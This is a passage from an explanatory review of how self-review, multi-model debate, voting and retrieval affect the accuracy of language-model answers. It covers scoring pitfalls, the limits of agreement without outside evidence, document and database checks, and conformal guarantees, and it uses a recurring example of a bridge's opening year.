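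The error can also make revision look harmful. Reviewing its work lowered the 2B model's score on the GSM8K mathematics problems by 21.3 points under prompts that often left it too little room to finish. After Chen and colleagues fixed the prompts and raised the length limit, the drop was 1.7 points.

When an unreadable answer becomes readable, the answer itself may also change, so some of these gains could be real. To check, Chen and colleagues kept each model's written reasoning and forced the model to finish with a valid option letter or number. The 9B model's gain on MMLU shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3. Across the eight tests where unreadable answers were most common, forcing a valid answer typically removed about 71% of the difference between the total change and the change among readable answers. The rest might be real correction or an effect of asking the model for its answer again.

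Larger models have the same problem. Tencent's Hy3 seemed to gain 27.5 points on MMLU from reviewing its answers, but nearly half of its first answers had been unreadable. There was no change among the answers that were readable both before and after the review.

Jin and colleagues noticed during development that ARGORA's experts sometimes proposed answers that weren't valid options. Switching from such an answer to a readable one would count as a helpful flip, even if no argument had exposed a mistake. Researchers can address this by reporting how many answers are unreadable before and after revision, and by fixing the prompt or the scoring program before testing a gate.

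Scoring mistakes matter much less when they affect the answers before and after revision equally. Chen and colleagues' original scoring program wrongly rejected about 28% of the readable answers to a set of mathematics problems because it didn't recognise equivalent expressions. Fixing this raised the accuracy figures considerably but barely changed the measured effect of revision.

### Settings chosen on the test data

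Reporting the best of many settings exaggerates the gain, because the best result is partly luck. Jin and colleagues chose ARGORA's default override from the same grid of results they used to evaluate it. Its net gain of two answers tied with one other for the highest among the 40 combinations of measure and weight. With GPT-5-mini, the override gained two answers on murder mysteries but lost two on MMLU-Pro and one on team allocation, a net loss of one. This is a somewhat fairer test because that model played no part in the choice of default, although the questions were the same.

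The choice of scoring formula has a larger effect. On GPQA Diamond, ARGORA made 12 helpful flips and 10 harmful ones with the default formula (p = 0.416), and 15 helpful and 6 harmful with the best formula for that set (p = 0.039). Jin and colleagues selected the best formula using the correct answers. They say that its result is an upper bound and that a real system could not select a formula this way.

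Chen and colleagues took more care to avoid this. They chose each threshold on half of the questions and kept the answers to the other half encrypted until the choice was final. In the most promising case, the 9B model on TriviaQA, the gate scored only half a point higher than the better of two fixed policies, never revising and always revising. It was not clearly better than a random gate.

Running many tests creates a similar problem. With seven benchmarks and no real effect on any of them, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 can be as high as 30%. A simple adjustment is to divide 0.05 by the number of tests. ARGORA's argument stage has 12 tests across both models with the default formula, which lowers the threshold to about 0.004. Only GPT-5-mini's result on team allocation has a p-value below that.

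### Harm hidden in an average

Corrections can help overall and still make results worse for one kind of case. Suppose a designer tests a gate on questions about 900 well-documented bridges and 100 obscure ones.

| | Helpful flips | Harmful flips | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-documented bridges | 36 | 10 | +2.9 points |
| Obscure bridges | 2 | 9 | −7.0 points |
| All bridges | 38 | 19 | +1.9 points |

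The overall result has a p-value of about 0.01, so a designer who saw only the last row would probably approve the gate. But people who ask about obscure bridges would then get worse answers than before, and they may be the least able to notice.

ARGORA's overrides without a gate were similarly uneven. They gained one answer on MedQA and lost four on team allocation, half of the total net loss of eight. Using these results to allow overrides on medical questions and block them on team allocation would be another way of tuning on the test data, and each group had fewer than six flips. A designer should name the important groups before the test, collect enough flips in each, and check any new rule for a group on fresh questions.

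## Why agreement without evidence cannot guarantee that an answer is true

Testing a system on questions with known answers shows how often it is right, but can't guarantee that its next answer is true. Even statistical methods that use labelled answers only limit the error rate over many similar questions. If a system's only information about the year a bridge opened comes from its models' training text, extra judges, longer debates and better gates can't guarantee the answer either.

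This limit applies to contingent facts, which could have been otherwise, such as the year a bridge opened. It applies when the system always gives an answer and chooses it by a rule that uses only model outputs, such as answers, arguments, confidences and verdicts. Such a system may be right 99% of the time, because most of what people write about well-known facts is true, but no such rule can guarantee that a particular answer is right.

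### Two worlds with the same text

Suppose everything online about the bridge's opening goes back to one local history, which gives year A. That could have happened in two ways.

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Year the bridge opened | A | B |
| Local history | Gives A, correctly | Gives A, because the historian misread a date |
| Text the models learned from | Repeats A | Repeats A, in the same words |
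| Models' arguments, confidences and verdicts | The same in both | The same in both |
| Council minutes, on paper in the town archive | Give A | Give B |

The rule receives the same input in both worlds, so it gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one of them. If the judge model prefers B and the gate lets B through, the system is right in the second world and wrong in the first. A tenth judge or another round of debate only adds text that is the same in both worlds.

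Randomizing the answer doesn't help. If the system answers A with probability *q*, it is right with probability *q* in the first world and 1 − *q* in the second, so it can't be right more than half the time in both.

The same argument applies to the minutes, so evidence doesn't bring certainty either. In a third possible world, the clerk wrote down the wrong year. But the minutes can help to tell the first two worlds apart because they depend on the opening itself.

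The argument also matters much less for famous facts. One careless historian could cause every text about a small town's bridge to give the wrong year, but for the same to happen with a world-famous bridge, thousands of journalists would have had to make the same mistake. Models still can't strictly guarantee the famous bridge's year, but the remaining doubt is negligible.

*Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) describes an experiment close to this case. The researchers invented records with two possible values, such as the state of a warehouse dispatch, and picked the true value at random so that nothing a model had learned in training could help identify it. The model saw three earlier reports, which could be out of date or wrong, and had to choose one value. The true value could enter only when a program read the source record and wrote the value in directly,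 without asking the model to agree. In each run, 12 of the 128 updates were readings of this kind.

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, also concludes that factual truth lies outside the model and that, in the worst case, no signal inside it can certify an answer. But the paper's theorems are about when a model must end up more confident than its components justify, which is a different question. Karpowicz points out that an overconfident answer may still be correct.

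### The best guess from the same data

The two worlds need not be equally likely. Suppose 60% of bridges with the same kind of written record as this one opened in the year the record gives, and 40% in the other year. Someone who knew this and had read everything the models had read would answer A and be right 60% of the time.

No system that relies on the same data can do better. Once the data are fixed, its output has no further connection with the true year. If it answers A with probability *q*, its chance of being right is

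0.6 × *q* + 0.4 × (1 − *q*),

which is highest when *q* = 1, at 60%. In general,

chance of a right answer ≤ chance of the most likely answer, given the data.

The data here include the prompt and everything any of the models learned from. A second model can therefore raise the limit if its training text included something the first model's did not, such as a scan of the minutes, but not by commenting on text that both learned from.

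Information theory has a corresponding result, the data-processing inequality. It uses mutual information, which is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits:

information the output carries about the fact ≤ information the data carry about the fact.

If both years are equally likely at the start, there is one bit of uncertainty. Data that always leave the odds at 60 to 40 reduce this to 0.971 bits, so they provide only 0.029 bits of information about the year. The system's output can't contain more information about the year than that, however many times the system rewrites, summarises or debates the data.

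*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses this inequality to set a ceiling on the reliability of any model, however large. Information can be missing from the input, the model can lose some of it when representing the input, and it can lose more when writing the answer. A better model can reduce only the last two losses. The paper measures reliability as the share of the initial uncertainty that the output removes, so the ceiling for the bridge would be 2.9%, even though the best guess is right 60% of the time.

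The inequality also applies when models pass messages to one another. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares one model that has the full context with a group of models that exchange summaries. The single model could write the same summaries and then apply the group's decision rule, so the best possible single model does at least as well as the group. Real models can overlook things in a long context, so dividing up the work could still help in practice.

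Models can lose evidence they started with as they discuss a claim. Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, gave models evidence about claims and had them debate. One debate design kept 88% of the original accuracy, but a score for how well the evidence supported the models' statements fell by 43%. A design that kept returning to the evidence retained 98% of that score. Shin's proof that support can't grow on average assumes that each round depends only on the one before, so it doesn't cover debates in which the models reread the source every round. Shin also doesn't claim that debate never improves accuracy.

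### What a vote can and cannot add

Voting does not remove this limit, because any error the members of a group share remains after the vote. A group is still often more accurate than its members. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that the members' errors are partly independent and cancel out, while the information they share remains.

Take questions with two possible answers and three judges, each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

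0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%.

Now suppose all three judges hold the same false belief on 10% of questions. On the other 90%, their errors are independent and each judge is right 8 times out of 9, so each judge's overall accuracy is still 80%. The majority is right on 96.6% of the questions with independent errors and wrong on all the questions where the judges share a false belief, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 96.6% = 86.9%.

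| Judges | Majority right, independent errors | Unanimous verdict right, independent errors | Majority right, 10% shared false beliefs | Unanimous verdict right, 10% shared false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.6% | 98.5% | 86.9% | 86.2% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 99.9% | 89.0% | 83.3% |
| 9 | 98.0% | over 99.99% | 89.9% | 75.7% |

The majority's accuracy can't exceed 90%, however many judges vote. A unanimous verdict also becomes less likely to be right as the group grows. With nine judges, at least one will quite likely make a mistake on an ordinary question and break the unanimity, but nobody dissents on a question where all of them share the false belief. With 19 or more judges, a unanimous verdict would be wrong more often than right. Even with three, a 2–1 majority is right 88.9% of the time, slightly more often than a unanimous one, because the dissent rules out a shared false belief.

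Real models don't share beliefs this perfectly, so few real groups would show such an extreme reversal. But the overlap in the example is realistic, because the correlation between two judges' errors is 0.44, well within the range that Kohli measured between pairs of models.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) defines a "shared-error floor", the chance that all the models agree on the same wrong answer, and notes that no measure of agreement can detect these errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one. Discussion doesn't necessarily expose a shared error either. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that groups of some small open models reached confident agreement on false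 claims, and that who talked to whom had little effect on a group's final position.

ARGORA has the same problem. In the main tests with GPT-4o-mini, its experts were unanimous on 1,819 of the 2,454 questions, which left the arguments and the judge nothing to change. Based on the published counts, at least 207 of those unanimous answers were wrong. ARGORA made 758 errors before any override, and at most 551 of them can have come from the other 635 questions, because the arguments corrected 84 of those. The unanimous answers were therefore at most 89% accurate. A stronger model could probably have answered many of the missed questions correctly, so this figure isn't a limit for current models.

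Jin and colleagues acknowledge that ARGORA can't guarantee a true answer if its experts all make the same mistake, or if it has no reliable outside signal. Their judge can't provide that signal for the bridge, because the transcript it reads would be the same in both worlds.

### Whether debate moves models towards the truth

A real system may be well below this upper bound, so debate could still bring it closer. *Debate or Vote* credits most of the gains from debate to voting and offers a mathematical model of why the discussion itself adds so little.

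In this model, each debater holds tokens for each answer and gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the tokens. After each round, it adds one token for every answer it has seen, including its own. Suppose A is right and a debater has three tokens for A and two for B, so it answers A 60% of the time. It then sees five answers from debaters with the same token counts. On average, three of them are A, which gives it six A tokens out of ten, still 60%. In one debate it may see four A's and rise to 70%, and in another it may see only two and fall to 50%, but these changes cancel out on average.

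Such a process is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. The result requires that debaters update by counting answers in this way, and that each debater's belief equal the average belief of the debaters whose answers it sees, as happens when identical models all see one another's answers. In the experiments, mostly with small models, the debaters' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts.

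The same paper proves that a vote among independent answers becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows, provided that each model is more likely to give the right answer than any other. If the models are most likely to give the wrong year, then by the same mathematics the vote becomes almost certain to be wrong.

The researchers also tried to steer debate towards correct answers. Over seven sets of questions, ordinary five-round debate among copies of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 70.8% accuracy. When each debater had a 30% chance of adopting the previous round's majority answer, the average rose to 75.8%, still below the 76.9% from a simple vote. A version that kept any correct answer once a debater gave it reached 82.9%, but it needed the answer key, as the early self-review experiments did.

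Several later papers dispute how widely the martingale result applies:

- *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that beliefs drift towards the right answer if debaters give more weight to confident answers and confidence is higher when an answer is right. Starting with more varied answers also helps, by raising the initial chance of success.
- *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) objects that real models also criticise what they read. If training makes this criticism favour the truth, debate improves accuracy.
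- *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a majority vote. One of its assumptions is that a correct answer is present at the start.
- *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) argues that the result doesn't carry over to creative writing, where there is no fixed list of answers to count and a judge scores quality on a continuous scale.

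These are good reasons not to conclude that debate is useless. But in the first three, the gain comes from something already connected to the truth: informative confidence, criticism trained to favour right answers, or a correct answer in the group. These can raise average accuracy towards the limit set by the data, but they can't distinguish between the two worlds in the bridge example, where the models' confidence and criticism are the same whichever year is right.

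### Facts that appear only once in training

The two-worlds argument leaves open how often models will be wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) estimates this for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that would let anyone work out one from the others. Birthdays are the paper's main example, and a bridge's exact opening day is similar.

The estimate depends on the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Facts that appear once matter because they indicate how many facts don't appear at all. If a birdwatcher has seen many species only once, there are probably many more they haven't seen. In the same way, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

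The theorem applies to base models, before any training to be accurate or to admit ignorance. With probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ *w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*) ÷ √*N* − miscalibration,

where *w* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question and *N* is the number of training examples. Miscalibration measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training text, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small. For birthdays, *w* is 364. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, the model must get at least 18% wrong, less any miscalibration.

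If there are only two years in which a bridge could have opened, *w* is 1, so the formula subtracts 2 and the bound is uninformative. The two-worlds argument still applies in this case, but it doesn't give an error rate.

Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which contrasts arbitrary facts with facts that anyone can determine by systematic rules. *Innovation* (2026) separates two conclusions that people draw from that work. The weaker is that a calibrated model must produce some falsehoods. The stronger is that it produces them at roughly the rate at which facts are missing from its training, with an error term that shrinks as the number of possible unseen statements grows.

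A complete system can still avoid false answers. Kalai and colleagues describe one that never gives them because it uses a database of answers and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) makes a similar point against an earlier impossibility proof, which treats any departure from the single correct answer as an error. Admitting ignorance departs from the correct answer but isn't a false statement, so a system that declines to give the bridge's opening year isn't wrong in either world. The paper still argues that a model which generalises from limited experience to an open world can't guarantee that it is correct.

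Comparing a model's repeated answers can help identify facts it never learned, because guesses tend to vary. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 version of their work, tested a simple check on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a factual question twice and gave no answer if it judged the two replies inconsistent. The check reduced errors for every model but also removed some right answers. It can't catch a false date that a model learned well, because the model will probably give the same date both times.

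### Answers that follow from the question

The main objection to this argument is that models often correct themselves without outside information. They find mistakes in proofs, solve puzzles on a second attempt and redo calculations, even though the data-processing inequality seems to rule out such gains.

Review can improve a model's answer to an arithmetic problem without new evidence, because the problem already determines the correct total. The best possible guess from the problem alone is therefore always right, and a model gets it wrong only when it hasn't done the calculation or has made a mistake. Self-review did so well on satisfiability puzzles for the same reason.

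Kalai and colleagues give an example of each kind. In 2025, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one D. R1 couldn't work out an unpublished birthday this way, however long it reasoned, because nothing in the question determines the date.

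*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explains that Shannon's measure of information misses this difference because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer gains nothing from a worked solution, since the problem already implies it. The paper proposes measuring what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and by that measure computation can create useful information. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) similarly distinguishes more search, which can expose what fixed data already imply, from observation or independent verification, which can add something new.

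So the objection is also relevant to some facts about the world. Suppose one text says the bridge opened on the same day as the town's railway station, and another gives the station's opening date. A model may have learned from both without connecting them. Debate could then produce the right year without new evidence, because the training text already implied it. But if the first text is wrong, the same reasoning leads to a wrong year.

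| Question | Do the question and supplied text settle the answer? | What more computation can do |
|---|---|---|
| How many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK"? | Yes | Find the answer and check it |
| Which values satisfy these logical conditions? | Yes | Find the answer and check it |
| What does this strongly encrypted message say? | Yes, in principle | Very little, because the calculation is too long |
| When did the bridge open, with the minutes supplied? | Yes, if the minutes are right | Reduce mistakes in reading them |
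| When did the bridge open, with nothing supplied? | No | Approach the best guess from the training text |

The encrypted message, an example based on one by Kalai and colleagues, shows that an answer can be derivable in principle but not in practice. Even for an easier problem, agreement among models doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, since they may all make the same mistake. A program that checks every step can guarantee it, if the program is sound and someone has stated the problem correctly.

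Many practical questions require both facts and calculation. A system needs two dates and a subtraction to say how many years passed between the opening of a bridge and the opening of a road. More computation can correct the subtraction, but ten models agreeing on the result is not evidence that the dates are right.

### When a person simply knows

A person may settle the bridge question without a document or a search. Whether their answer counts as evidence depends on how they learned the year. Someone who attended the opening would remember year A in the first world and year B in the second. Their memory is evidence because it comes from the event itself, independently of the models' training text.

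Suppose such witnesses are right 95% of the time, whichever year is correct. The models' data make A 60% likely, but the witness says B. The odds in favour of B are then (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × (0.95 ÷ 0.05), or about 12.7 to 1, which makes B 93% likely. A system that always followed such witnesses would be right 95% of the time, compared with at most 60% for any rule that used only the models.

If the person had only read the local history, they would say A in both worlds, and their agreement with the models would add no evidence for A. They might sound just as certain as the witness, so the system should ask how they know. Some people can't say how they know, perhaps because a parent who worked on the bridge told them the year long ago. The system can't check such a source directly, so it has to rely on the person's record on similar questions.

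## Bringing in evidence, and declining to answer when there is none

Few systems can ask someone who witnessed the bridge's opening. Most have to get their evidence from documents, programs or databases, which settle different kinds of question.

| Evidence | What it can settle | How it enters the decision | What someone can dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document, such as the council's minutes | Whether and when something happened, if the writer was in a position to know | As an argument for or against an answer, with its source attached | Whether it is genuine, concerns the right bridge, or copies another source |
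| A program that computes | Whatever follows from its inputs, such as the years between two dates | As a result that replaces the model's own arithmetic | The inputs and the code |
| A reference value from a trusted database | A value that specialists have already checked and filed under a known name | As a test of the answer, with the correct value supplied if the answer fails | Whether the entry is current and uses the same definition |

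A program's result is only as reliable as its inputs, except when the question is about the program itself. For example, the best evidence of whether a program crashes on a certain input is to run it on that input.

### Building the argument graph from documents

In Freedman and colleagues' experiments, a model wrote the arguments in the graphs from memory. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) builds the graph from retrieved passages instead. A search tool finds the five or ten passages most relevant to a claim. A language model labels each one as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and the system drops the irrelevant ones. The model also labels which of the remaining passages support or contradict one another. The claim and every remaining passage start with a base score of 0.5, and the quadratic energy model, the alternative to DF-QuAD mentioned earlier, calculates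 their final strengths. The claim counts as true if its final strength is 0.5 or above.

People can contest a passage's base score or its label. In one example, a user thinks the study behind a supporting passage is poor and the one behind a contradicting passage is good. Changing the passages' base scores to 0.1 and 0.9, respectively, lowers the claim's strength to 0.46, which changes the verdict to "false". Two passages can affect each other, so the graph isn't a tree. Freedman and colleagues' proof that every change moves the answer in the expected direction therefore doesn't cover it. Such a system should show users the effect of a change before applying it.

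Zhu and colleagues tested ArgRAG on health claims, using passages from Wikipedia, and on political claims, using passages from Reddit discussions. The table gives the accuracy with ten passages.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini, health | GPT-4.1-mini, health | GPT-4o-mini, politics | GPT-4.1-mini, politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 84.0% | 83.8% | 77.1% | 72.5% |
| Model reads the passages and answers | 72.2% | 67.0% | 71.3% | 71.6% |
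| ArgRAG | 85.5% | 89.8% | 81.3% | 80.4% |

Simply giving these small models the passages made them less accurate than giving them nothing. With ArgRAG, the same passages improved accuracy, though by only 1.5 points for GPT-4o-mini on health claims. Giving every passage the same starting score worked better than basing scores on the search tool's ranking, but it also means a Reddit comment counts as much as an official record until something contradicts the comment.

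### Checking an answer against a reference value

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks up evidence only after the model has answered. A program picks out each checkable claim, such as a compound's molecular formula, and compares it with databases and physical laws. If a claim fails, the system gives the model the reference value and asks it to answer again.

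A wrong answer stays wrong unless the check detects it and the model then repairs it. A right answer becomes wrong only if the check raises a false alarm and the model then breaks the answer. Adding the two groups gives

error after correction = initial error × (1 − detection × repair) + (1 − initial error) × false alarms × breakage.

Detection is the share of wrong answers that the check flags, and repair is the share of those that the model then gets right. False alarms are the share of right answers that the check flags, and breakage is the share of those that the model then gets wrong.

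Suppose detection is 0.3, repair 0.9, false alarms 0.05 and breakage 0.2. If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the check catches 60 and the model repairs 54. The check also flags 40 of the 800 right answers, and the model spoils 8 of them. That leaves 154 wrong answers, so the error rate falls from 20% to 15.4%. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers are wrong at the start, the model repairs about 5 and spoils about 10, so the error rate rises from 2% to 2.4%.

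This is the earlier accuracy formula with each rate written as a product of two others. The recovery rate is the detection rate times the repair rate, or 27%, and the harm rate is the false-alarm rate times the breakage rate, or 1%. At these rates, checking increases the overall error whenever the initial error is below about 3.6%. When the initial error is 20%, perfect repair would lower the final error only from 15.4% to 14.8%, while doubling the detection rate would lower it to 10%.

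Polat and colleagues found a similar imbalance in practice when they tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on 528 prompts. Across properties, the models repaired 80% to 97% of the errors the check caught, but detection rates varied far more.

| Property | Errors detected | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 82% | 22% | 4% |
| Formation energy (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements) | 19% | 31% | 24% |

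These error rates exclude replies in which the program found no answer. For molecular formulas, the equation predicts 4.5% after correction, close to the 4% observed.

Detection was the main limit because the program had to recognise a value in the model's prose and link it to the right substance before checking it. The program caught none of the 57 wrong formation energies from Qwen3-235B. Claude Haiku 4.5, tested separately, got half of its molecular formulas wrong, and checking barely helped because the program couldn't read their subscript characters. A designer might wrongly blame the model or the database for failures in the program that reads the answers.

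Detecting an error without supplying the right value didn't help either. Polat and colleagues added a second check that flagged a formation energy when a model's repeated answers disagreed. The share of errors detected rose from 19% to about 94%, but accuracy didn't improve. The new check also flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's right answers, and when the models redid flagged answers, only 46% came out correct. Asking the models to critique themselves without tools didn't improve results for any of the properties tested.

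The weaker models gained the most on molecular formulas. The error rate fell from 46% to 1% for Qwen3-235B and from 20% to 2% for DeepSeek v4 Pro, but only from 10% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 1% to 0% for GPT-5.5. On physical constants, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 started with every answer right and got a few wrong after checking. An outdated reference value caused these errors, and correcting it eliminated them.

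Reference values can also use a different definition from the answer. The check flagged 116 answers about band gaps, a property of materials that affects how they conduct electricity, but 107 of those answers were correct. The models had given measured values, while the database held calculated ones, which tend to be lower. A bridge database could cause the same problem if it recorded the date of the opening ceremony and the question was about when traffic first crossed.

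The check must also cover the quantity the user asked for. On 52 tasks such as calculating a molar mass, checking only the underlying facts left accuracy roughly unchanged (80%, compared with 83% before). Checking the final calculation as well raised accuracy to 90%, mostly because Qwen3-235B improved. So a system that says how many years passed between the openings of the bridge and the road should check both dates and the subtraction.

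Looking up a value before the model answers is sometimes better than checking the answer afterwards. When the researchers supplied the correct formation energy with each question and told the model to restate it, 1% of answers were wrong or missing, compared with 33% when the system checked afterwards. But they had supplied the right record automatically, whereas a live search found a usable record for only 23 of 101 formation energies, though it found all 141 molecular formulas. If the system can reliably find an entry by name, it should look it up first. Checking afterwards saves lookups when most answers are already right and false alarms are rare.

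### When the document is wrong

Retrieved text can correct a model's wrong answer, but it can also lead the model to abandon a right one. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models 1,294 questions and gave them documents in which the answer was sometimes altered. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus did so 31% of the time. When only the document was right, both adopted its answer about 90% of the time.

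Models adopted a wrong value less often when it was far from the truth, and more often when they had low confidence in their own answer. These tendencies offer little protection in the bridge example, because years A and B are both plausible and the model was trained on little text about the bridge. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models adopt a source's error more readily when they already rated that wrong answer as plausible.

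The models in ClashEval are old, but recent studies still find the problem. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 abandoned correct knowledge in about 57% of cases when all the retrieved text was wrong. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-35B, on questions it could answer correctly alone. When given a wrong set of facts and allowed to use its own knowledge, the model answered only 8.2% of these questions correctly.

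Pham Van and Tran argue that no fixed rule, such as "trust the document", can work everywhere, because the best choice depends on how often the documents are right. Suppose the model gives A, a document gives B, and the model is right 70% of the time on such questions. If there are only two possible years and the two sources make mistakes independently, their odds multiply, as they did for ARGORA's graph and judge. If the documents are right 90% of the time, the odds for B are (0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.3 ÷ 0.7) = 3.9, so B is 79% likely. If they are right only 60% of the time, B is 39% likely, and the system should keep A. A designer can estimate the document's reliability by checking a sample from the same source.

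The size of the disagreement doesn't show which side is right. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ARGORA uses to compare its graph with its judge, stays the same if the two sources swap places. Pham Van and Tran tested a method that gives a document more weight the more the document disagrees with the model. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B could answer without a document, this method gave a wrong answer for 70% of the documents that were wrong, compared with 20% when the model simply read the document.

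Their own system has the model write notes on what it knows about each fact in the context, and estimates how reliable each note is. It then combines the notes with the context, weighing each by its reliability, which for the context is assumed, and shows the user the answer from each source. When the context was wrong, the notes raised Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy from 8.2% to 67.0% on questions it could answer without the context. There was no gain on questions where the model lacked the knowledge, so for an obscure bridge the system would still have to find a better document.

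### Several sources, one mistake

A second document is a poor safeguard if it is a copy of the first. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched a sample of 200,000 English news articles and found a near-copy from another outlet for 18.9%. The true share is probably higher, because many copies fell outside the sample.

They also showed models false reports about invented people, so that the models had no knowledge of their own to use. The table gives the share of these false claims that each model accepted.

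| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro used the note well, but without it accepted every false claim when the three reports were worded differently. Different wording doesn't make reports independent, since a newspaper or a chatbot can easily rewrite one story. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites earlier findings that models can recognise a report's source and still fail to use that information.

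Copies of a single source can also count as confirmation in an argument graph. Suppose ArgRAG finds one web page that gives year A and the council minutes, which give year B. The page and the minutes attack each other, and the claim "the bridge opened in year A" gets a final score of exactly 0.5. If the search instead finds three pages that all copy the same local history, and the model labels them as supporting one another, the claim's score rises to 0.93. It stays at 0.93 even if someone raises the base score of the minutes to 0.9. With only one page, the same correction lowers the claim's score to 0.39 and changes the verdict.

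So the system should group copies before it builds the graph and count each group once. Metales and colleagues tested this on real news articles into which they had inserted claims. Phi4's acceptance of false claims that spread by copying fell to 9%, from between 57% and 67%. Acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2.

Comparing the wording caught none of the rewrites that language models produced. A second test, which looked for people, places and other names missing from the earlier report, caught most of them, but it recognised only 17% of natural reports that drew on the same source. Neither test can detect outlets that agree on a false story without copying each other. For an important date, a system should trace the claim to a record made at the time of the event.

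### What to do when no evidence turns up

If the search finds nothing reliable, the system still has four reasonable choices.

| Choice | What the user might read | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | "I found no reliable record of the opening year." | A wrong year would cost much more than no year |
| Answer with a stated confidence | "Probably year A, about 60% likely." | The user can act on a guess, and the percentage comes from checked cases |
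| Present the dispute | "A local history gives year A and a guidebook gives year B. Neither cites a source." | The sources conflict and the user can judge between them |
| Pass the case on | "I have asked the town archivist." | Someone can find the record, and the answer is worth the delay |

The system should answer rather than abstain when its chance of being right exceeds weight ÷ (1 + weight), the same threshold as for an override. Here the weight is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one, and abstaining scores zero. Pham Van and Tran use a weight of 1. If year A is 60% likely, answering makes sense up to a weight of 1.5. For a plaque, where a mistake might do ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is about 91%, so the system should abstain or ask the archivist.

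These percentages shouldn't come from the model's stated confidence unless somebody has checked it against results. In the chemistry study, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by 13.9 points on average. The share of a reply's checkable claims that passed the database check was closer to actual accuracy, with a gap of 9.3 points.

ArgRAG instead answers from the model's memory when the model labels every passage irrelevant. That answer may be a good guess, but users who expect documents to support every verdict need to know when none do.

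### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal methods use labelled cases to decide how cautious a system must be to meet a chosen target. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies them to long answers. The system splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those below a cut-off set using the labelled cases.

Suppose a designer has nine answers about other bridges and has checked every claim in them. For each answer, the designer notes the highest score that the system gave to a false claim, and puts the nine values in order:

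0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.38, 0.47, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90.

The target is that at least 80% of answers should contain no false claim after the deletions. The cut-off is then the value at position

(number of labelled answers + 1) × target, rounded up,

which here is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth value is 0.70, so the system deletes every claim with a score of 0.70 or less. If the new answer describes a stone bridge (0.95) over a certain river (0.80) that opened in year A (0.60), the user reads about the stone and the river but gets no year.

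The rule works because the new answer's highest false score, though unknown, is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions when all ten scores are sorted, provided the new answer comes from the same mix of cases as the other nine. In eight of those positions, the score is no higher than the cut-off, so the system deletes every false claim.

A 90% target would raise the cut-off to 0.90 and leave only the claim about stone. A 95% target would require a tenth value, which doesn't exist, so the system could guarantee 95% only by returning nothing.

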